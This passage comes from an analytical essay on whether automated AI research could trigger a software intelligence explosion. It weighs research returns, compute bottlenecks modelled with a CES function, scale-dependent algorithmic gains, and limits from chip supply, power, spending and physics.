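| 50 times | 3.6 | 4% | 2.0 |

The loop crosses the threshold at about seven times a year. Ho's best guess is above that, and the older estimate is below it. Ho's 80% range covers every row of the table.

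ECI scores don't show which speed is right. At 6.5 points for each unit of the logarithm, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency with no growth in training compute would raise the best score by about 15 points a year. A threefold yearly gain and 4.5 times as much training compute each year would raise it by about 17. The actual rise since late 2024 has been about 14 points a year. We would need to know how much compute recent models took to train to tell the two speeds apart, and there is little public data on this after 2024.

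The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues left out the computing power that companies use to run AI researchers, because they didn't know its share of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use averaged 5% of research spending over that time, total effort grew more than a third faster than the calibration assumes, and the ratio falls from 1 to about 0.7 unless efficiency also sped up. But the ratio understates r when effort has jumped this recently.

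The elasticity of 6.5 may be too high. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more training compute, so in a simple comparison between models, some of the gains from algorithms look like gains from compute. With an elasticity of 5, each ECI point would have to add 20% to research effort.

The survey figure could overstate or understate the current gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Even if it is correct, an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point changed, and they expect that each point now adds more to research than earlier points did. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, those points added an average of 19% each, which is above the threshold.

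The calibration also leaves out feedback that doesn't pass through model capability. Cheaper ways to run AI researchers could push total feedback above 1 even if the main loop is below 1 on its own, but Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is currently weak because METR's agents gained little from larger budgets. More capable models also earn money that companies can spend on chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year, although investors still fund most of their spending.

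### Why Naam finds a much wider gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and concluded that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion. He called his calibration tentative in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026).

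Much of Naam's case rests on data from OpenAI. Its models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than those their coding benchmark scores had suggested they could do alone. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Naam also cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If companies need better AI just to keep progress from slowing, AI could be contributing a great deal even while the pace stays steady.

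The wider gap probably comes from a stricter measure of what AI adds to research. The 9% figure treats a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. But research also requires computing power, and one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts salaries at only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If human work counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies the total by about 1.6. Spread over 16 ECI points, this is 3% per point, a fifth of the 15% that the loop needs if r and the capability elasticity are unchanged. If engineers are only twice as productive, it is 1.5% per point, or a tenth of what the loop needs.

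The factor of 1.6 matches the rise in OpenAI's experiments, but this may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from different companies and measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way to estimate AI's contribution, from what companies spend on running AI researchers. Research on the trade-off between larger models and longer thinking implies that one ECI point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If running the AI accounts for 10% of research spending, one point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which is the same range as Naam's.

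Progress would slow much more if the loop fell short by a factor of five to ten than if it fell short by less than two. Suppose that staff and chips stop growing, r is 1 and there is no duplication penalty. With a loop strength of 0.6, the first five doublings of algorithmic efficiency take about nine times as long as the first doubling. With a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, they take 20 to 25 times as long. With no feedback, efficiency grows linearly and they take 31 times as long. On Naam's figures, self-improvement alone would therefore produce nearly linear progress.

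But the gap could close quickly, because it depends on how much of the research AI does. If AI researchers' share of spending rises from 10% to 30%, one ECI point adds 4.5% to 9% to research effort, even if the models don't get better at using their abilities. With r at 1, their share must be at least half for the loop to reach the threshold, and on the lower estimate of a point's effect, the loop never reaches it. With Ho's tenfold software progress, a share between a quarter and a half would be enough. These figures assume that AI researchers stay equally useful as their share grows, but they might become less useful if experiments become the bottleneck.

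Patel argues that AI will soon be as good as the best human researchers and that this will compress a great deal of progress into a single year. If so, measurements made while AI still needs frequent help are of little use for predicting what follows. Naam had already argued that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face diminishing returns. In his view, running more copies in parallel mostly helps them solve problems faster and helps much less with harder ones. He thinks a self-sustaining loop would probably require repeated conceptual breakthroughs.

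Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which weakens that argument but doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has also seen no strong diminishing returns so far.

An estimate from November 2026 supports Naam's side. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But the rise in spending doesn't rule out an explosion, because progress in chips also took more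 and more research, and r for chips was still about 5.

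## Can more thinking make up for scarce computing power?

Estimates of r treat people and computing power as parts of a single research effort that grows over time. If AI took over the research, the number of researchers would grow faster than the computing power. A company that makes a thousand copies of its best AI researcher doesn't get a thousand times as many chips, and AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Testing a new training method, for example, usually means training a model with it. Sceptics therefore expect a growing number of AI researchers to end up waiting for a fixed number of experiments. Because improvements get harder to find, each one also takes more experiments than the last, so progress would slow down even if the researchers made perfect use of every chip.

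The AI copies also need chips to run. A commenter on the forum post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guesses that human researchers with a fifth of their current computing power would improve algorithms about half as fast. If AI did all the research, the commenter guesses, the same cut would make progress about 3.5 times slower, because the company could run fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate how automation could make research more dependent on chips.

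### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of thinking that people and AI do, and α (alpha) is the weight of computing power. Y is research effort, which sets the pace of progress if there is no duplication penalty and discoveries don't get harder. The function takes a kind of average of K and L. At ρ (rho) = 1 it is an ordinary weighted average, so enough thinking can replace any amount of computing power. As ρ falls, the scarcer input counts for more. When ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on Y, however much thinking is available.

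Suppose the inputs have equal weights, both start at 1, and ρ is −0.2. The pace of progress then also starts at 1. If computing power stays at 1 while thinking grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards 0 and the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5. Since 1/ρ is −5, the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. So with computing power fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however clever and fast, could not make progress more than 32 times as fast.

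| Thinking, with computing power fixed | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought puts economists' estimates between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

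A 32-fold speed-up would still be enormous, but loop strength would fall long before progress reached that ceiling, because extra thinking would add less and less to research effort. At ρ = −0.2, 1% more thinking adds 0.5% to research effort at first, 0.28% once thinking has grown a hundredfold, and 0.2% once it has grown a thousandfold. If better software helps only by adding thinking, progress accelerates only if r is above 2 at the start, above 3.5 after the hundredfold increase, and above 5 after the thousandfold one. Most estimates of r for AI software are below 2.

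### Two readings of the same purchases

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use data on what AI companies buy to estimate how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research. They measure the ease of substitution with σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and scarce computing power puts no ceiling on research. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of computing power eventually holds research back.

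If thinking and computing power are substitutes, a loop in which AI does the research keeps accelerating when λ + φ is above 1. If they are complements, φ alone has to be above 1. But if φ were above 1, even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

If a company can easily replace people with computing power, it should buy much more computing power per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages. To test this, Whitfill and Wu collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In their baseline model, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power. That makes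 σ about 2.6, so the inputs are strong substitutes.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The number of such experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute used to train those models, so if both grow tenfold, the number stays the same. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

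The two results are opposite because they rely on opposite price trends. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that it can replace other inputs. But the models grew faster than the price of computing power fell, so an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive. Spending a growing share on something that has become more expensive suggests that nothing can replace it. The data cover only what companies bought, so they can't show whether a small experiment would have taught the researchers as much as a large one.

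The data are also weak. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10%. The two figures may rest on different definitions of training. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

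Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the baseline σ fell to 0.89, which is below 1 but too close to 1 to tell whether σ is really above or below it. They also mention a reason to doubt the baseline model. If the raw amount of computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer.

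More than a year later, researchers still had no better estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites only Whitfill and Wu on this question. Its own model leaves out experiments and counts only the chips that run AI researchers. In the model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI both takes over more research tasks and does more work per chip. If AI only takes over more tasks, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over them. If it only does more work per chip, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. Both improved fast enough in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli says this share is not a probability. A shortage of chips for experiments could lower it.

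*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the opposite simplification by assuming that computing power, rather than labour, limits progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

If small experiments can replace large ones, researchers can run far more experiments on the same chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that small experiments are an adequate substitute. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together,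 these improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for other improvements still brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained two kinds of model at several sizes: the transformer and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If this trend continues, the gap grows to about 350 times at the scale of 2023 models. At that scale, a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data reduces the computing power needed by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes produced 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could account for.

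Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from applying a few old ones to ever larger training runs. The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern type becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero.

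If computing power stopped growing, this part of algorithmic progress would stop too, no matter how many AI researchers were working. The researchers would also find it harder to discover an advance like the transformer, because its advantage might not show in a small test. Conversely, many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale, according to a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whom Ho cites in his post for Epoch AI.

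This also weakens the case for an r above 1. Estimates of r credit research effort with all the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If some of the gains came from larger training runs, r is lower than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and "min" means the smaller of the two. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further adds nothing until the company has more computing power.

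They also suggest why the future might differ. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the main result depends on what Ho calls a heroic extrapolation, across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on better training data or on the later training that teaches models to reason. Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

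Even without any dependence on scale, AI progress would slow if computing power stopped growing. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon and more computing power for the rest. If only software kept improving, at its present pace, the time horizon would take about twice as long to double. AI researchers would have to more than double the pace of software progress to make up the difference.

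### Do the experiments get cheaper too?

Forethought argues that estimates from factories make computing power look like a tighter limit than it is. They typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas AI could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. Most also measure the effect within about a year. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around the input that has become plentiful. Reorganising might take a factory years but fast AI researchers only days or weeks.

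Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Forethought mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one. At ρ = −0.4, even unlimited thinking would make progress just 5.7 times as fast. The researchers' guess may be too high, but if it is roughly right, the value of ρ from manufacturing must be wrong for AI research.

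A more fundamental objection is that researchers need experiments rather than chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, Y doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and loop strength is r again.

Better software makes more experiments possible only if experiments on models of a fixed ability stay useful. If the experiments have to keep up with the company's best model, better software doesn't allow more of them, because the company also uses it to improve that model. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ over this same disagreement.

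Forethought answers that the world can now run fewer experiments near the scale of the largest models than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If those experiments were a bottleneck, it argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it didn't. But a single company may have expanded its research compute in step with its largest model, in which case its researchers would not have noticed a shortage. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the larger training runs kept the measured rate of progress up.

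The simplest version of the formula also fits the historical record poorly. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers grew by only three or four. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs are equally important today, computing power must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. That is hard to believe, given that a small team transformed image recognition that year. The formula also predicts that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computing power as it got cheaper, but the share has grown.

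This objection is much weaker if what matters is the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models. That number has not grown by orders of magnitude, and companies have had to buy far more computing power just to maintain it. People who think computing power tightly limits progress should therefore state the limit in terms of large experiments.

Some ways to improve AI may also avoid large experiments. Forethought lists extrapolating from small tests, designing better tests, building better tools around a finished model and having models produce their own training data. Computing power is a bottleneck only if it limits all of these approaches.

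Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of computing power would then make little difference until thinking had grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, a thousand times as much thinking makes progress about ten times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, which suggests that the shortage would matter earlier.

The two sides are closer in their forecasts than in their arguments. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, yet he gives a similar jump about a 15% chance, which is within Forethought's range.

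### Waiting for the training run

Even with enough chips to run every experiment, AI researchers have to wait for the results, and running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten the wait. They can use the time to plan for each possible result, and may learn to recognise failing experiments early and stop them.

The largest training runs, which can take months, matter more for the feedback loop because they produce the next generation of AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can use better algorithms to shorten the run or to train a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Suppose its largest run takes 90 days (the numbers here are invented). If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the company can train an equally capable model in 45 days. Or it can train for 90 days again with twice the effective compute, which adds about 4.5 points to the model's score on the Epoch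 Capabilities Index.

If the company always chooses the better model and efficiency doubles with each generation, every run takes 90 days. The company can train about four generations a year, so effective compute grows exponentially, by a factor of about 16 a year.

If efficiency quadruples with each generation, the company can halve the length of the run and still double effective compute. Runs of 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on never take more than 180 days in total. Training time therefore makes acceleration harder but doesn't rule it out. Researchers have to find twice as many doublings of efficiency for each generation, in ever shorter intervals. Some improvements don't require training a new model, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, giving it better tools or training it further.

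### What an experiment would have to vary

Since records of past spending can't settle the question, the best evidence would come from the randomised trials that Ho and his colleague called for, especially if the trials varied labour as well as computing power. Whitfill and Wu planned such trials in 2025, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed them among the data they would like to have. They note that these experiments are expensive and suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour.

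AI labour would also make trial results more informative. With equal weights and a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the amount of thinking speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is 0, 40% if it is −0.2 and 38% if it is −0.4. No realistic trial could distinguish these speed-ups. A survey of research managers, the cheapest proposal, couldn't distinguish the values of ρ either, though it could show which input is currently scarcer. A hundredfold increase in thinking, which a company can achieve with AI agents but not with people, would give speed-ups of 10, 6 and 3.9 times for the same three values.

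The trial would also need a team with a hundred times as much of both thinking and computing power. Agents who repeat each other's work add little, and without this comparison that loss would look like a shortage of computing power.

The closest thing to such a trial so far is METR's test of agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, which counted the cost of both running the agents and their experiments. But the agents decided how to divide the money, so the results don't show what extra thinking achieves when computing power is fixed. A training run in that contest also takes less than two minutes, so the test can't show whether researchers need experiments at the scale of the largest models. To find that out, Ho would like someone to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with much more computing power and to include better data and later training.

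AI companies may already have some of the evidence. At OpenAI, token use per researcher has grown far faster than the number of experiments, the kind of imbalance the formula describes. If OpenAI published how much faster its researchers found improvements over the same period, outsiders could roughly estimate ρ without a new trial.

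## How far can chips, energy and physics stretch?

A fixed stock of chips could hold AI researchers back, but AI companies are still adding chips very quickly. That growth could end when computing reaches the maximum that the available energy and the laws of physics allow, or when companies reach a limit on how fast they can add chips, such as the number that the world's factories can make in a year.

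If computing power multiplies by 2.5 each year, it takes 15 years to reach a ceiling a million times higher than today's level, and growth can stay exponential for most of that time. A ceiling ten times higher still would add only two and a half years. A limit on how fast computing power can be added can end exponential growth immediately, however high the ceiling is. For example, if factories' yearly output of chips stops rising, the stock of chips grows only linearly from then on.

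### Growth in chips, power and spending

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, and perhaps 16 million of these were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

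| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 1.8 times |
| Electricity use of all data centres, forecast for 2024–2035 | 1.05 to 1.14 times |

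The figure for agents, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is based on an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. If the figure is right, companies can add AI researchers faster than they can add computing power for experiments.

The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. These doubling times imply that computing per watt grows by roughly 40% a year.

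Using the four companies' own results, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

The last row of the table grows far more slowly than the rest. Data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the International Energy Agency projects that they will use 700 to 1,700 a year by 2035, according to *AI Chokepoints*. AI chips alone needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that doubled every year, AI chips would use about 2,800 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, well above the agency's highest projection for all data centres in 2035. If the agency's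 projections are right, AI cannot keep growing at its present pace.

### Which shortage comes first?

An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, predicted that companies would run short of power first and chip manufacturing capacity second. It still projected that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be possible by 2030, a jump in scale like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

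According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects shortages of chips and memory, rather than power, to hold AI back by 2030. He thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, which would be enough to meet the demand that some analysts foresee. S&P Global forecasts that demand from US data centres will rise from 76 gigawatts in 2026 to 134 in 2030, or about 15 a year, according to the commentator daveshap in *Why AI is slowing down in 2026*. BloombergNEF expects only 106 gigawatts by 2035.

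But 20 gigawatts a year is linear growth. If AI's power use doubles annually from 10 gigawatts, it rises by 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. About 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that share, the country would need 29 extra gigawatts in the third year, more than Patel's 20. Money would run short later than power. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost $500–600 billion, less than the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

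In late 2026, the scarce resource is chips installed in buildings that have power. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, and the price of renting them had risen about 30% by May. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

A delay of this kind moves growth into a later year. A cancelled data centre may not reduce the total, because its chips can go elsewhere as long as other buyers are waiting for them. The number of chips sold is therefore a better guide to growth than the number of announced or cancelled projects, though some of those chips are still waiting for a building. Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in use assumes that chips wait three months, and it falls to 12 million if they wait six.

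Computing projects could involve longer waits as they grow. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A large data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new factory for advanced chips four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* concluded in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait. Investors would want to see returns from one step before paying for the next, so longer waits would slow growth. On this reasoning, a company would first own a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035, instead of 2030 as the trend suggested.

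The argument relies on typical construction times, but determined companies can build faster. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The leading companies hadn't slowed down by November 2026, when Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on computing power was tripling every year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Both can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025 they used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years, and after that they couldn't grow much faster than the total.

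### Can spending outgrow the economy?

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If it doubled every year, it would exceed world output within about seven years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have taken most of the existing supply, spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their computing power, even with better chips. Such growth in spending would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

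Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast is $1.1 trillion for 2027, then $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. This forecast shows what investors consider normal, but it is weak evidence that spending will stop growing, because forecasts for several years ahead are often cautious.

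The table below shows how the world's stock of AI chips would grow in three scenarios. All three start with a stock of 1 that has been growing 2.5 times a year, and ignore chips wearing out. In the middle column, chip performance for the same price improves by 30% a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the past.

| Year | New capacity keeps growing 2.5 times a year | Spending stays flat, chips improve 30% a year | Spending stays flat, chips stop improving |
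|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 39 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 98 | 8.1 | 4.0 |

If spending stops growing, the stock's growth rate falls from 150% to 78% within a year and then keeps falling towards 30%. But the stock still grows eightfold in five years, or 13-fold if chips improve by 50% a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use. Epoch AI likewise says that a slowdown in spending would not mean a "wall". Growth is linear only in the last column.

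These differences look smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. If training runs grew at the same rate as the stock of chips, the three columns would correspond to gains of about 30, 14 and 9 points over five years. Better algorithms would add to each gain.

### How little energy can a calculation use?

Better chips get more computing out of the same power, but physics limits how far this can go. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

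*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. The memory's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) falls, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much, and this takes heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and draws around 700 watts, so each calculation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The real gap is smaller, because multiplying or adding two numbers erases many bits. If each calculation erases 1,000 bits, a number chosen only for illustration, the gap shrinks to a factor of 240,000.

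Ordinary chips will stop improving well before that, because they have to charge the wires between transistors, some current leaks away, and signals need enough energy to stand out from thermal noise. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) takes such losses into account and estimates that CMOS, the standard technology for making chips, could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was then.

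If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years and a 240,000-fold gain takes 37. Going beyond 200-fold would require a different kind of chip. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy. But reversible computers have to run slowly to save much energy, so they would need many more chips to do the same work in the same time.

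### How much better could the software get?

Software can also improve only so far. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much room for improvement will remain when AI can first do all AI research. It assumes that training such an AI takes about 10²⁸ calculations. A human brain does perhaps 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning, so training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this factor between 100 and a million.

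People are not the most efficient learners either. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about a billion pieces in 30 years. By the standards for training language models, that is far too little data for a system of that size, and much of it has nothing to do with the person's work. AI developers could use better data, as well as learning methods that evolution could not, and copies of an AI could share what they know without putting it into words. Forethought thinks such advantages add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

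Multiplying these ranges implies that software on fixed hardware could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. Forethought admits that the estimate involves a lot of guesswork and that nobody has seen gains this large before. It lowered the upper end because some of the advantages might overlap.

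Even a distant ceiling can slow progress early. In Forethought's model, the returns to research, r, start at a central estimate of 1.2, fall by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, and reach zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10¹¹ times the starting efficiency, the middle of the range, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow after a sixth of the doublings. Software is then only about 70 times as efficient as at the start and could still improve more than a billionfold. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than half of the doublings.

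Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that this process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates assume, for convenience, that r declines steadily, which Forethought says could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed high until software was close to its ceiling, acceleration would last much longer.

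### Loops through factories and money

So far, better chips have come from outside the feedback loop. AI could also design chips, help build factories and power plants, and earn the money to pay for them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests such loops could make society change 10 or even 100 times as fast.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which advances in one sector make research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth keeps accelerating if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of making discoveries.

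Suppose, as an example with invented numbers, that the loop through software has a strength of 0.6 and the loop through chip design 0.3. Either would fade on its own. But chip designers use AI software and software researchers use chips, so each technology also helps the other. Say that a doubling of chip efficiency leads to half a doubling of software efficiency, and a doubling of software efficiency leads to 0.6 of a doubling of chip efficiency.

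Growth accelerates if the effects of the two technologies on each other, multiplied together, exceed the product of the amounts by which each loop falls short of 1. The software loop falls short by 0.4 and the chip loop by 0.7, which multiply to 0.28. The cross-effects are 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.30, so the two loops accelerate together. If both cross-effects were 0.5, their product would be 0.25 and the acceleration would fade. A small error in one of these numbers can therefore reverse the result, and nobody has measured any of them precisely.

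In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as AI took over more tasks fast enough.

Construction time could slow growth long before then. If a new chip factory takes four to five years to build, only one round of construction fits within those six years. Better chip designs can go into existing factories, and better software can run on existing chips, so these feedback loops run much faster. Construction delays slow the acceleration but don't rule it out, as in Burtsev's model. Epoch AI suggests that robots and AI planning might shorten construction, though it calls this very speculative.

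AI already brings in revenue that its developers can spend on renting more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such earnings could relieve shortages of computing power and data. But $45 billion is a small fraction of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies spend on AI chips and data centres, so most of that money still comes from sources other than AI revenue.

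### Five years and fifty

The physical limits on chips are too far away to matter in the next five years. The stock of chips could grow a hundredfold, eightfold or fourfold in that time, depending on spending and construction. None of these outcomes rules out acceleration through software alone. Software could reach its own limit within five years only if progress had already sped up a great deal.

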